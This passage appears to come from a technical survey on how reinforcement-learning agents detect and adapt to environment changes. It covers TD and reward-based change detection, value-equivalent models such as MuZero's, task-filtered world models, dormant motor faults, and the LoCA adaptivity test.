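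The two errors responded differently in the third experiment. A 600-gram quadcopter flew around the corners of a square until a sudden force knocked it off course. In simulation, the observation error rose from below 0.25 to above 0.5, but the reward error rose only slightly. In the real-world version, someone hit the quadcopter with a broomstick. The observation error again peaked, while the reward error fell slightly.

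Domberg and Schildbach explain that the effect of a blow on the reward error depended on how far away the next corner was, because the quadcopter earned small rewards for approaching a corner and a large one for reaching it. A small reward error therefore may not mean that the blow did little lasting harm, even though the quadcopter regained its balance both times. They conclude that prediction errors can be used to detect an abnormal situation but not to determine what it means for the task. Their experiments are individual demonstrations without false alarm rates, and some other changes they tried were indistinguishable from noise in the average observation error.

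Their later system, described in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, monitors both errors, partly because reward can be sparse or delayed. In one test, three motors in a simulated four-legged robot slowed to a third of their speed, and the fall in reward revealed the fault.

### Why a TD error can mislead

TD errors can come late. If the reward at the end of the five-state corridor vanishes, the agent records four errors of zero before the −1. In a corridor of 100 states, it would record 99 zeros first.

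A TD error of zero also doesn't show that a state's value is correct. After the trapdoor opens, state 1 is worth nothing, but the agent still values it at 0.656. The step to state 2 has a TD error of 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.656 = 0 because the value of state 2 is wrong by a matching amount. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains this using the Bellman error, which is the average TD error with the sign reversed. It equals the difference between a state's value error and the discounted value error of the next state, so the two can cancel. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) proves that the values are all correct if and only if the Bellman error is zero for every state and action. In practice, an agent can't check that condition, because it visits only some states and tries only some actions.

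The TD error depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the world. If the agent turns back from state 3 to state 2, the TD error is 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 ≈ −0.15, although the corridor hasn't changed. An agent that explores or changes its policy will produce many such errors.

Learning also produces errors. Suppose all five values start at zero and the agent corrects each one fully after every step. It records an error of +1 when it leaves state 5 on its first walk, +0.9 when it leaves state 4 on its second, and +0.81 when it leaves state 3 on its third. The errors move back through the corridor until all the values are correct. In a deep network the process is less orderly because each update changes both the value being corrected and the value it is compared with.

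Randomness adds errors that never go away. If the corridor gives its reward only half the time, state 5 has a value of 0.5, and every exit produces a TD error of either +0.5 or −0.5.

Finally, the TD error misses changes off the agent's route, like the lava that became safe to cross. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes a test called Local Change Adaptation, in which the agent can go to either of two goals, worth 4 and 2, and then the first goal's reward falls to 1. The best policy changes across the whole environment, but an agent with accurate values has a TD error only when it reaches the first goal. If the second goal's reward had instead risen to 5, an agent that always went to the first would have had no TD error. Even an agent that finds the change may not use it well. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement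 Learning Methods* (2022) reports that both of the deep model-based methods it examined adapted poorly to local changes in reward.

### Turning errors into alarms

Single errors are so noisy that most detectors combine many of them. Lomonaco and colleagues subtracted a long-term average of the agent's reward (over 50 episodes in one case) from a short-term average (over six). When the difference fell below a threshold, the agent began to protect what it had learned. The long-term average serves as the expected reward, so the method needs neither a world model nor a value function.

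In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) measured how well this kind of smoothing works. In their task, one agent sees the colour of a goal and sends a message to a second agent, which has to move to the goal. Halfway through 40,000 training episodes, they either changed which landmark earned the reward or gave all the landmarks new colours. The new colours mattered because the agents' messages depended on the old ones.

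A statistical test compared recent values with slightly older ones and raised an alarm when their distributions differed enough. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva applied it to the raw return of each episode, to the average return over eight episodes, R̄, and to a measure of how abruptly that average was changing:

Vₑ = β(R̄ₑ − R̄ₑ₋₁)² + (1 − β)Vₑ₋₁

Here V is a running measure of variability, not a value function, e is the episode number, and β = 2/3 sets how much the latest change counts. The table shows averages over three runs for each change.

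| What the test monitored | Delay after new reward | Delay after new colours | False alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw return | 18,424 episodes (one run; two missed) | 4,178 episodes (one run; two missed) | 0 to 0.3 |
| Average return | 104 episodes | 52 episodes | about 300 |
| Variability of the average | 251 episodes | 262 episodes | 8 to 11 |

The average return had the shortest delay, but it also gave 300 false alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67. Alarms at random times would have had a similar delay at that rate. The variability measure gave a false alarm only about once every 2,000 episodes, so its delay of about 250 episodes is much better than chance, provided the false alarms were spread evenly over training.

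A trained agent with a fixed policy is easier to monitor. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) uses thousands of recorded normal episodes to estimate how much the reward usually varies at each time step and how rewards at different steps are correlated. Its test then gives less weight to noisy steps. Suppose an episode has two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a fault lowers both by 1. The plain sum falls by 2, which is only 0.2 of its standard deviation. If each reward is divided by its variance before adding, the sum falls by about one standard deviation.

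They set the alarm threshold to allow a false alarm in 5% of artificial runs assembled from randomly chosen normal episodes. They then raised the penalty for movement in three simulated control tasks. A fixed policy keeps making the same movements when the penalty rises, so observation error would not have changed. The weighted test detected the higher penalty in every run, usually within a few episodes. In the Pendulum task, a test on the plain average failed even when the penalty had tripled.

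However, because of the weighting, an alarm does not always mean that the average reward has fallen. When Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pendulum, their test could detect lower rewards at the heavily weighted steps even though the average reward had risen. Lengthening the pendulum lowered some rewards but slightly raised the heavily weighted ones, which made the test unreliable. Running it alongside two standard tests solved the problem but slightly reduced sensitivity.

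It is also possible to test the value function itself. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, examine recordings for a change in Q, the value of taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards. For each possible change time u between the start T₀ and the end T, they estimate Q separately from the data before and after u. One version of their test statistic is

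maxᵤ [√((u − T₀)(T − u)) / (T − T₀)] × average |Q_before − Q_after|

The square-root factor gives less weight to times near either end, where one of the estimates uses little data. To find out how large the statistic could be by chance, the method multiplies the recorded TD errors by random numbers many times and recalculates the statistic each time.

This test avoids one weakness of the ordinary TD error, because the optimal Q depends on the environment and not on the agent's current policy. It should also be unaffected by a change in how often the agent visits each state. But it needs plenty of data from both sides of the change, so it is better suited to reviewing past data than to triggering an emergency stop. Applied to a study that sent activity prompts to medical interns' phones, the test detected changes, and using only data from after the latest one added about 100 steps a day per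 person in some specialties.

*Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) combines the two approaches. Its method looks for change points in the sequence of rewards, then uses the difference between old and new Q-values to measure how much each change matters.

### Does a fall in reward come too late?

In *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) object that reward-based detection generally needs timely rewards and hand-set thresholds. In *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, Lee and Shim (2025) say that many existing detectors are slow, or unstable when rewards are sparse. For example, a robot rewarded only at the end of a job may break something long before a missing reward reveals the problem.

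Both papers monitor the agent's behaviour instead. Lee and Shim count the edits needed to turn one sequence of visited states into another. The trapdoor changes the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, which takes two substitutions, so their method could detect it without any reward. But when the reward vanishes, the sequence stays the same and the count is zero. A helpful shortcut from state 3 to state 5 takes one edit, but the count doesn't show that the change is an improvement. The TD error shows this because it is positive (0.9 × 1 − 0.81 = +0.09).

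Liu and colleagues compare summaries of the agent's states, actions and rewards from successive rounds of training. In their example, these summaries shift clearly when textures and lighting change, so a shift doesn't necessarily mean the task has changed.

Defenders of reward-based detection can argue that reward is the only one of these signals that measures success at the task by definition, so an agent that earns less than before is doing worse, whatever the cause. This argument holds only to the extent that the reward function reflects what the task requires. Domberg and Schildbach note that a single number rarely captures everything a robot's owner wants, and they recommend additional checks, such as whether the robot can keep its balance.

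TD errors can also reveal a problem sooner than rewards do. In the corridor, the trapdoor produces a TD error two steps before the missing reward was due. In *To Err is Robotic*, Du, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) used TD errors to detect failures early in robots that grasp objects and open doors. They trained a value function on human demonstrations, with a reward of −1 for every step before success and no discounting, so a value of −40 means the robot should need 40 more steps. Ten steps later, the value should be −30. If the object has slipped and the value is −45, the TD error over those ten steps is −10 − 45 + 40 = −15. The robot then withdraws its arm and tries another approach.

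In one recorded attempt, the alarm came a few frames after a plastic lime slipped from the gripper. The method raised average success rates by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 50 on a real robot. Retrying at regular intervals helped less, so the timing of the alarms mattered. A false alarm only made these robots try again, but the detector might be less useful where an alarm stops a production line.

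A value function can't give an earlier warning when only the reward has changed. If the corridor no longer gives a reward, its first four steps are unchanged, so no detector can find the change until the agent leaves state 5.

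## What does a model trained only to predict value notice?

The trapdoor in the corridor produced a TD error because it sent the agent to a state with a lower value than usual. A world model can also learn by predicting rewards and values instead of frames, as MuZero's does. Repainting the walls doesn't increase such a model's prediction error, as long as it still recognises the states. But it can miss a change in dynamics that doesn't affect value yet.

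### Models that give the same values

The obvious requirement for a model is that it predicts the right next state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a weaker one, based on the Bellman update. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state, the update is

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γv(s′)]

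where E averages over the actions a that the policy might choose and the next states s′ that might follow. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if it gives the same update as the environment for every policy and function in those sets.

A wrong model can meet this requirement. In the five-state corridor, states 3, 4 and 5 have values 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and a step forward from state 3 always leads to state 4. Suppose a model predicts that the step leads to state 5 with probability 9/19 and otherwise leaves the agent in state 3. The average value of the next state is then 9/19 × 1 + 10/19 × 0.81 = 0.9, exactly the value of state 4. The update is therefore correct, although the model never predicts state 4.

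Adding functions to the set exposes such mistakes. If v is 1 in state 4 and 0 everywhere else, the update for the same step is 0.9 in the real corridor and 0 in the model. Each function adds an equation that the predicted probabilities have to satisfy. With five possible next states, any four probabilities determine the fifth, so four sufficiently different functions rule out everything but the true probabilities. Adding a weighted sum of functions already in the set rules out no more models. The set of policies matters too, because a model can be wrong about any action that no policy in the set takes. Grimm and colleagues proved that with all policies and all functions, only a perfect model qualifies.

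Requiring only value equivalence is useful when a network is too small to predict everything. Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of models for two simple grid games and a pole-balancing task. They trained some models for value equivalence and others to maximize the probability of the recorded transitions. Planning with the value-equivalent models generally earned more reward, especially when capacity was most limited.

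If the set contains every function, though, a model also has to predict irrelevant features, such as the background of an image. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by considering only true value functions. It requires each policy in a chosen set of policies to have the same value function in the model as in the environment. Many models can meet this requirement even when the set contains every policy, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in the real environment. Features that never affect value can behave in any way in these models. In one such model of a grid with four rooms, the agent often moved diagonally, which the real grid doesn't allow, yet every policy had the right value.

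MuZero's training is close to this idea but covers fewer policies. For a simplified MuZero and under a smoothness assumption, Grimm and colleagues proved that a constant times the training loss is an upper bound on the squared error in proper value equivalence. But the bound applies only to the policy that collected the data, while the planning guarantee requires equivalence for all deterministic policies. If training leaves out the only optimal policy, the model may underestimate its value and the planner may never choose it. Adding a loss for stored past policies slightly raised MuZero's median score on 57 Atari games.

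### An error measured in value

A value-aware loss measures how far a model is from value equivalence. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, describe a family of such losses, the simplest of which is

L = (E_model[V(s′)] − E_env[V(s′)])²

The error in predicted value is the squared difference between the average value of the next state under the model and under the environment. Decision-relevant prediction error also uses values, but it uses them to weight the errors in separate features.

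Suppose a push leaves a block at spot A or spot B. The model has correctly learned that the probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and then a change to the table reverses them. The KL divergence between the new distribution and the model's is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76 nats. The value-aware loss depends on the values of the two spots.

| Value of A | Value of B | Average under the model | Average under the environment | Value-aware loss | KL divergence |
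|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 16 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 16 | 1.76 |

When both spots are worth 5, the reversal doesn't change the value of the push, so the loss is zero. When B is worth 0, the same reversal removes most of the value of the push. In the last row the change is an improvement, but squaring the difference removes its sign, so a detector should keep the signed difference.

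A working agent sees one outcome per push instead of an average, which adds noise. In the second row, before the reversal, the model predicts an average value of 4.5. This is off by 0.5 when the block stops at A and by 4.5 when it stops at B, so the mean squared error is 2.25. After the reversal, the error is 18.25, which is the same 2.25 from noise plus the loss of 16.

For an agent whose value function agrees with its model, this error is closely related to the TD error:

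δ = (r − r̂) + γ(V(s′) − E_model[V(s′)])

The first part is the reward prediction error, and the second is the discounted value error. Like the TD error, the value error gives no information about states the agent doesn't visit.

Value error is zero by construction for any change that doesn't alter the values of the outcomes. But these are the agent's learned values, which may be out of date. Suppose someone cuts a hole in the table at B while the agent still values both spots at 5. After the reversal, nine pushes in ten drop the block through the hole, and the value error for the push is still zero. The agent can learn of the loss only from later rewards. Model-value inconsistency would miss it too, as it would on the oiled table.

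If the goal moves, the error can even have the wrong sign. Suppose A was worth 5 and B was worth 0, but the goal has moved and those values have swapped. When the probabilities of reaching A and B reverse, the true value of the push rises from 0.5 to 4.5, but an agent still using the old values would record a fall from 4.5 to 0.5.

Learning values for several goals makes such blind spots rarer. If the agent also had a goal for which A was worth 5 and B was worth 0, that goal would give a loss of 16 even when the main goal gave zero. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) works out how many goals an agent needs for its values to determine the dynamics completely. One goal is enough if outcomes are certain, the number of states is finite, and no two states have the same combination of reward and future value. When outcomes are random, the paper's guarantee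 requires at least as many goals as states.

Letcher and colleagues also recovered models from trained agents by searching for dynamics that satisfied the Bellman equation for all of an agent's goals at once. With twenty goals, they recovered an almost perfect model of a four-room grid with random teleporting. Four goals were enough for a two-jointed arm, even though its state space is continuous. Those goals concerned only the arm's position, yet policies trained inside the recovered model were nearly optimal at reaching target speeds. An agent may therefore learn more about the dynamics than its current goal requires. Letcher and colleagues didn't test changed environments, where the learned values would be out of date.

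### MuZero's model away from its usual behaviour

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how close MuZero's model comes to value equivalence in practice. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Then they ran the same sequences of actions in the game and the model, and compared the discounted rewards.

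For the agent's own policy, the errors were close to zero over short sequences but grew with length, even within the 5 or 10 steps used in training. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its data. In all three games, errors were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the policies that the same agents learned later.

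To test whether the model could find good actions on its own, He and colleagues then replaced MuZero's value network with random play inside the model and let the search try all actions without a preference. This search partly worked in Cart Pole and failed completely in the other two games. MuZero normally guides its search with a learned policy that favours familiar actions. In Cart Pole, this guidance kept the search among action sequences whose values the model predicted more accurately.

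An agent that monitors value error could therefore mistake a change in its own behaviour for a change in the world. If an alarm made the agent try an unusual route, its model would probably predict rewards less well there, and the extra error would seem to confirm the alarm. The back of the door caused a similar problem for KL surprise in the grid maze.

### Bias when outcomes are random

The value-aware loss compares two averages, but training usually compares one outcome sampled from the model with one from the environment. Voelcker and colleagues proved that, for models that output probabilities, this adds the variance of the model's predicted values to the loss, so training favours models whose predicted values vary too little.

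In the block example, suppose A is worth 5 and B is worth 0, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the model has the same probabilities, its sample differs from the real outcome 18% of the time, with a loss of 25 each time, so its average loss is 4.5. A model that always predicts A is wrong only 10% of the time, so its average loss is 2.5. Training therefore favors the second model, even though its probabilities are wrong. That model values the push at 5 instead of 4.5, so an agent that added up its value errors would record an average shortfall of 0.5 per push even if nothing in the environment had changed.

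Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by drawing several samples from the model and subtracting the variance of their values. That variance is 2.25 for the model with the right probabilities and zero for the one that always predicts A. The corrected losses are 2.25 and 2.5, so the model with the right probabilities has the lower loss.

In small, randomly generated environments, the corrected loss reliably gave the most accurate values unless the environment was almost deterministic. In simulated humanoid tasks, it clearly improved agents trained with a MuZero-style loss, but it had less effect in simulated dog tasks. The correction doesn't fix a problem that arises because a MuZero-style loss also trains the value function. With a probabilistic model, the loss can pull the value of a predicted state towards that of a different state that really occurred, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend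 training the value function separately with ordinary TD errors.

The original MuZero avoids the variance problem because its model predicts a single hidden state. Voelcker and colleagues proved that, under continuity conditions, a single predicted state can have exactly the right average value. In the example, this would be a state with value 4.5, which corresponds to neither A nor B. That is enough for planning one step ahead, but a detector can't use it to identify a block at B as a normal, if less common, outcome.

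### High reward with inaccurate predictions

An agent can succeed even when its model predicts the future badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. They ran each model forward through recorded actions and compared its predicted latent states with encodings of what really happened. They scored the predictions on a scale where 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than always predicting the average.

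On the cart task, a TD-MPC2 model that received the exact physical state had a prediction score of 83% after 30 steps, and its agent earned a reward of 878. A version that received one camera frame and the true velocities scored 5%, yet earned 865. LeWorldModel, with three camera frames, scored 97% after ten steps but earned only 151. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also examined a single TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks. Across the tasks, reward and prediction score had a rank correlation of −0.11, which is not significantly different from zero.

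TD-MPC2 can succeed with poor long-range predictions because it plans only three steps ahead and uses its value function to estimate the reward after that. To test this explanation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed its reward, value and policy networks and planned with the latent predictions alone. They used a probe to read the physical state from the predictions, then scored each plan on that state. With enough lookahead, models trained on physical states still reached about 900 on the pendulum and cart tasks. Models trained on camera frames reached only about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on the cart. Both kinds solved the arm task, where looking one step ahead is enough.

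These results don't isolate the effect of training a model only to predict value, because DreamerV3 also learns to reconstruct frames, TD-MPC2 also learns to predict latent states, and LeWorldModel uses no rewards. The prediction scores mostly come from random movements, which may have disadvantaged the task-trained models, but reward and accuracy were still unrelated when each agent followed its own policy. High reward is therefore not evidence that a model's errors will help detect change. If a model scores only 5% after 30 steps, its accuracy can barely fall further, so its 30-step latent error could hardly be used to detect a change in the dynamics.

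### Why keep a general predictive loss?

The main argument for also training on frames or encodings is that a model learns too little from rewards alone. When rewards are rare, a value-based loss provides almost no training signal until the agent has found some. Voelcker and colleagues, who favour value-aware training, still needed an additional latent prediction loss to make any progress on the humanoid tasks.

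Hafner and colleagues compared the two sources of learning in DreamerV3 on 14 tasks. In one version, they stopped the reward and value errors from shaping the latent state, though the reward head could still learn to predict rewards from it. In another, they stopped the image reconstruction error from shaping the state. DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on reconstruction.

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced DreamerV2, reports a similar test on 55 games. Blocking the image error lowered the score in 51 games and raised it in 3. Blocking the reward error lowered it in 22 and raised it in 15. The paper suggests that latent states less specialised for past rewards may work better in new situations. An agent also needs states that work in new situations when its goal changes.

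The general loss doesn't have to involve pixels. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) replaced DreamerV3's image reconstruction with prediction of the next frame's encoding and tested the result in the survival game Crafter.

| What shaped the latent state, besides the usual KL terms | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Image reconstruction and reward (DreamerV3) | 14.5% |
| Encoding prediction and reward | 16.2% |
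| Encoding prediction without reward | 12.7% |
| Reward alone | 3.2% |

The difference between the top two rows is not statistically significant. Removing the reward signal lowered the score by a few points, while removing the general prediction loss eliminated most of the score.

None of these experiments measured how well the models detect changes, but the block example suggests why a general loss should help. Training only on value doesn't require a model to distinguish A from B while both are worth 5. A model that also predicts frames or encodings usually has to represent them differently, so its KL surprise can register the reversal. The agent can then use its value function to check whether the reversal matters, and check again if the goal moves. But KL surprise can also rise when walls are repainted, and a small model may use capacity for the walls that the block requires.

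## What happens when a feature the model learned to ignore starts to matter?

Suppose a video plays on a wall behind a robot arm. A model that must reconstruct every frame may use much of its capacity on the video, because the video covers more pixels than the arm. Researchers have therefore built task-filtered models, which learn to leave such distractors out of the latent state. This can make planning much more reliable, but an agent that has discarded a feature may be unable to learn that it has become important.

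### What counts as relevant

One approach trains the encoder with a bisimulation loss, which places two observations close together if they lead to the same rewards. For two states s and s̃ and the same action, the target distance is

d(s, s̃) = |r − r̃| + γ W(s′, s̃′)

Here r and r̃ are the two rewards, and W is the distance between the two distributions of next states, measured with d. Suppose two frames differ only in the colour of a signal light, and that colour stays the same over time and never affects reward. The rewards are equal and the next states differ only in the light's colour, so d = 0 + γd. Since γ is less than 1, d must be 0, and the encoder learns to give both frames the same latent state. Value-equivalent models can ignore the light's colour for a similar reason.

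Task-Informed Abstraction (TIA) trains two world models that jointly reconstruct the frame, and penalises one of them for containing information about reward, so that model absorbs the distractors. Islam and Huber (2026) consider it wasteful to train a whole model on irrelevant details, so in *TaskSense* they filter the image before encoding it. A small network uses the previous latent state to decide which patches of the next frame to keep, and dims the rest. Training penalises the network for the area it keeps. To keep it from hiding everything, training also requires the model to recover the agent's last action from the change between filtered frames. TaskSense matched DreamerV3 on ordinary control tasks and did better when there were visual distractions.

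*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger et al., 2026) keeps the regions of an image that the agent's actions change or that are predictable from one frame to the next. Everything else goes into a separate stream, which helps reconstruct the frame but is not used in imagined trajectories. With videos playing behind simulated robots, a variant that also learned from reward had the highest overall return of the methods tested.

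In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) divide LeWorldModel's latent vector of 192 numbers into 128 for what the agent can control and 64 for everything else, and use only the 128 for planning. When they added two coloured rectangles to the frames of a task with a two-jointed arm, CF-JEPA succeeded in 48% of trials and LeWorldModel in 7%. Without the rectangles, LeWorldModel did better, succeeding in 86% of trials to CF-JEPA's 61%.

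Two other methods can change their filter when the task changes. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a written description of the task to control the encoder. With eight moving lookalike distractors in view, its model, ConfigWM, kept on average 83.8% of the success rate it had without distractors, while rival models kept 42.0%. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) puts the filter after the encoder. Its model, MIST-WM, learns DreamerV3's usual latent state, plus a mask for each task that selects the parts of that state needed to predict reward.

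The table applies each definition to a signal light that the agent can't control and that doesn't affect reward.

| Method | A feature is relevant if | What probably happens to the light |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation loss | it affects present or future reward | the encoder drops it |
| TIA | it helps to predict reward | the distractor model absorbs it |
| TaskSense | it helps to reveal the agent's action | the mask dims it |
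| STARWM | the agent controls it or it is predictable | it may survive if its colour is steady |
| CF-JEPA | the agent can change it | it goes into the part not used for planning |
| ConfigWM | it belongs to the task described | the encoder drops it unless the description covers it |
| MIST-WM | it helps to predict reward in the current task | it can stay in the full latent state, but the mask hides it |

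Definitions based on control can exclude features that matter from the start, such as a traffic light, which drivers can't change but need to see. Definitions based on predictability can also exclude features that matter. Zhang and colleagues tested STARWM on videos of a shape that jumped to a random position at every step. DreamerV3's latent state contained the position almost exactly, while STARWM's had lost most of it. When the shape followed a predictable path instead, STARWM kept track of its position through 15 imagined steps. Dropping a random position is sensible if nothing depends on it, but a model that drops unpredictable features could also lose ones the task requires, such as which card a player has drawn from a shuffled deck.

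### A light that decides which goal pays

Suppose a robot can go to a left goal or a right goal, and both have always given a reward of 1. A light in the room is green in half of the episodes and red in the rest. Because the colour has never mattered, the encoder maps two frames that differ only in the light's colour to the same latent state.

Any statistic computed from the latent states, including latent error, KL surprise and ensemble disagreement, is then the same for both colours, so none of them would change if the light got stuck on red. Encoder collapse is the extreme case, in which this happens to every feature.

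Now the rule changes, so that the left goal gives a reward only when the light is green and the right goal only when it is red. The light behaves as before, so a model that predicted its colour perfectly would still have no observation error. The change affects only the rewards. A robot that always goes left now receives 1 in half its episodes and 0 in the rest.

| | Filtered model | Model that kept the light |
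|---|---|---|
| Mean squared reward error before the change | 0 | 0 |
| Just after the change, while still predicting 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After retraining | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average reward after retraining | 0.5 | 1 |

The reward error jumps at first, which can trigger an alarm. But the filtered model's best prediction is then 0.5, which is off by 0.5 every time, so its squared error stays at 0.25 however many episodes the robot collects.

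This remaining error looks just like irreducible noise. A model that predicts its own variance learns a variance of 0.25, the members of an ensemble all agree on 0.5, and a learning-progress reward falls to zero. However, the error is irreducible only for a model that can't use the light. For the left goal, the variance of the reward r given the latent state z splits into two parts:

Var(r | z) = E[Var(r | z, light)] + Var(E[r | z, light])

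The first part is the noise that remains when the colour is known, which is 0 here. The second part comes from not knowing the colour and makes up the full 0.25.

A model that kept the light in its representation soon learns that the left goal gives no reward when the light is red. It still predicts a reward of 1 for the right goal, so the robot goes right on red and gets the reward.

A filtered model's training loss determines whether it can recover information about the light. Under a bisimulation loss, a frame of the left goal with a green light now has a reward of 1 and one with a red light has a reward of 0, so the target distance between them rises from 0 to at least 1. An encoder that keeps training on new frames can learn to separate them. CF-JEPA's loss doesn't include reward, and the agent still can't control the light, so more training with that loss doesn't push the model to encode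 the light in the part used for planning.

An encoder that is frozen after learning to ignore the light can't later learn to represent it. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) describes a DreamerV3 agent that freezes its encoder and reward predictor after training and updates only its dynamics model. This suits a damaged robot whose task hasn't changed, because the robot can adapt without receiving rewards. In the room with the light, the agent's reward predictor would keep predicting 1 for both goals.

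### A colour bit that becomes relevant

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test in their gridworld. They added a second task in which the colour bit, previously a distractor, determined which of two goal cells gave a reward of 1. Entering the other cell ended the episode with a reward of −1.

Two models each had the same amount of noise on a single bit. In one it was the colour bit, and in the other it was a bit that flips at every step and is irrelevant in both tasks. On the original task, both models reached the goal in 97% of episodes. On the second task, the model with the noisy flipping bit stayed at 97%, while the model with the noisy colour bit fell to 82%, even though its total error was slightly lower (0.310 compared with 0.333). Of its 240 episodes on that task, 35 ended in the wrong cell and 8 ran out of time.

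This experiment measures how much poor colour predictions hurt performance, a milder problem than losing the colour altogether. The planner started each search from the true colour and had the exact values for the new task. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.8, enough to push a predicted bit to the wrong side of the 0.5 cutoff about 27% of the time. If the colour were missing, each goal cell would give a reward of 1 half the time and −1 half the time, so the expected reward would be 0 and the agent would have no reason to enter either cell.

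### A motor the robot never uses

An agent that keeps every pixel can still miss a change in something it never uses. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such changes dormant. Suppose a robot's wrist motor loses 80% of its strength, so a command *a* now has the effect of 0.2*a*. If the current task never needs the wrist, the command is always 0 and so is its effect, with or without the fault, but the next task may depend completely on the wrist.

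Nguyen and Huynh prove that no amount of watching can reveal a dormant change. Given the starting state, the probability of a sequence of states and actions is the product, over all steps, of

π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

The first factor is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and the second is the probability that state s′ follows. The fault doesn't change the policy. If it alters P only for combinations of state and action that the policy never produces, every factor in the product stays the same. The recorded data, and any statistic computed from them, then have the same distribution with and without the fault, so collecting more data doesn't help detect it.

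The raw frames and rewards contained the new rule about the light, and only the latent states lacked it. A dormant fault, by contrast, leaves no trace even in the raw data. For example, an agent that always walked around the lava collected no data showing that the lava had become safe to cross.

The proof holds only if the policy never uses the affected part. If the wrist motor has to resist gravity, or the agent explores with small random commands, the data contain some evidence of the fault, and detection depends on collecting enough of it.

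To find dormant faults, the agent has to do something it wouldn't normally do. Nguyen and Huynh give it a set of short test movements, each designed to exercise one motor. After each test, it compares the robot's response with two predictions, one for a healthy motor and one for a motor with a known fault. Suppose a command should turn the wrist 10 degrees with a healthy motor and 3.5 degrees with the known fault, which leaves the motor at 35% strength. If the wrist turns 4 degrees, the shortfall is 6 degrees, about 92% of the 6.5 degrees predicted for the known fault. The estimated strength is then 1 − 0.92 × 0.65, or about 40%.

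The agent uses each result to update the probability that each motor is faulty, then chooses the test that should most reduce the risk to future tasks relative to the resources the test uses. It also scales up its commands to compensate for the fault. Once it knows its next task, it uses the adjusted policy only if a cautious estimate of the return is high enough. Otherwise, it switches to a safe fallback.

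| Simulated robot | Faults found with chosen tests | Faults found with random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Hopper | 98.5% | 88.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 75.0% | 8.5% |
| Walker2d | 73.5% | 30.5% |
| Ant | 55.5% | 8.5% |
| Humanoid | 16.5% | 3.5% |

Choosing the tests well made a large difference on some robots, but most faults in the humanoid went undetected. In a separate experiment with a deadline, the detection rate rose from 20% with two tests to 48% with four. The method assumes that at most one part has failed and that someone has designed a test for it.

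### When the neglected goal becomes the better one

An agent can observe a change and still fail to adapt, because its model no longer covers the alternatives. The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test measures this in an environment with two goals. The first goal's reward drops from 4 to 1, while the second's stays at 2. After the drop, every training episode starts in a zone around the first goal that the agent can't leave. It sees the new reward many times but collects no new data about the rest of the environment.

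The testers then start the agent from all over the environment. To do well, it has to combine the new reward with what it learned earlier about reaching the second goal. Psychologists and neuroscientists use similar tests to find out whether animals and people plan with an internal model.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* starts with three simple agents that store their models as tables. All three learned the original task equally well, but only one adapted. It used its model to update the values of randomly chosen states, so what it learned about the first goal changed values everywhere. Another agent updated only the value of its current state, and because it was confined to the zone, the values outside never changed. The third agent's model predicted two steps ahead, and outside the zone its predictions were still based on the agent's old policy.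 The paper suggests that updating only the values of visited states partly explains why MuZero failed an earlier version of the test.

DreamerV2 and its predecessor PlaNet failed for another reason. In their test, a two-jointed arm could reach for either of two targets. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* compares the predictions of DreamerV2's reward head with different amounts of stored experience. With a large store, it predicted about 2.5 for the first target, which is what a model would learn from equal numbers of old rewards of 4 and new rewards of 1. With a small store, it correctly predicted 1 but had completely forgotten the reward at the second target. Clearing the store when the reward changed didn't help, because the model again forgot the rest of the environment.

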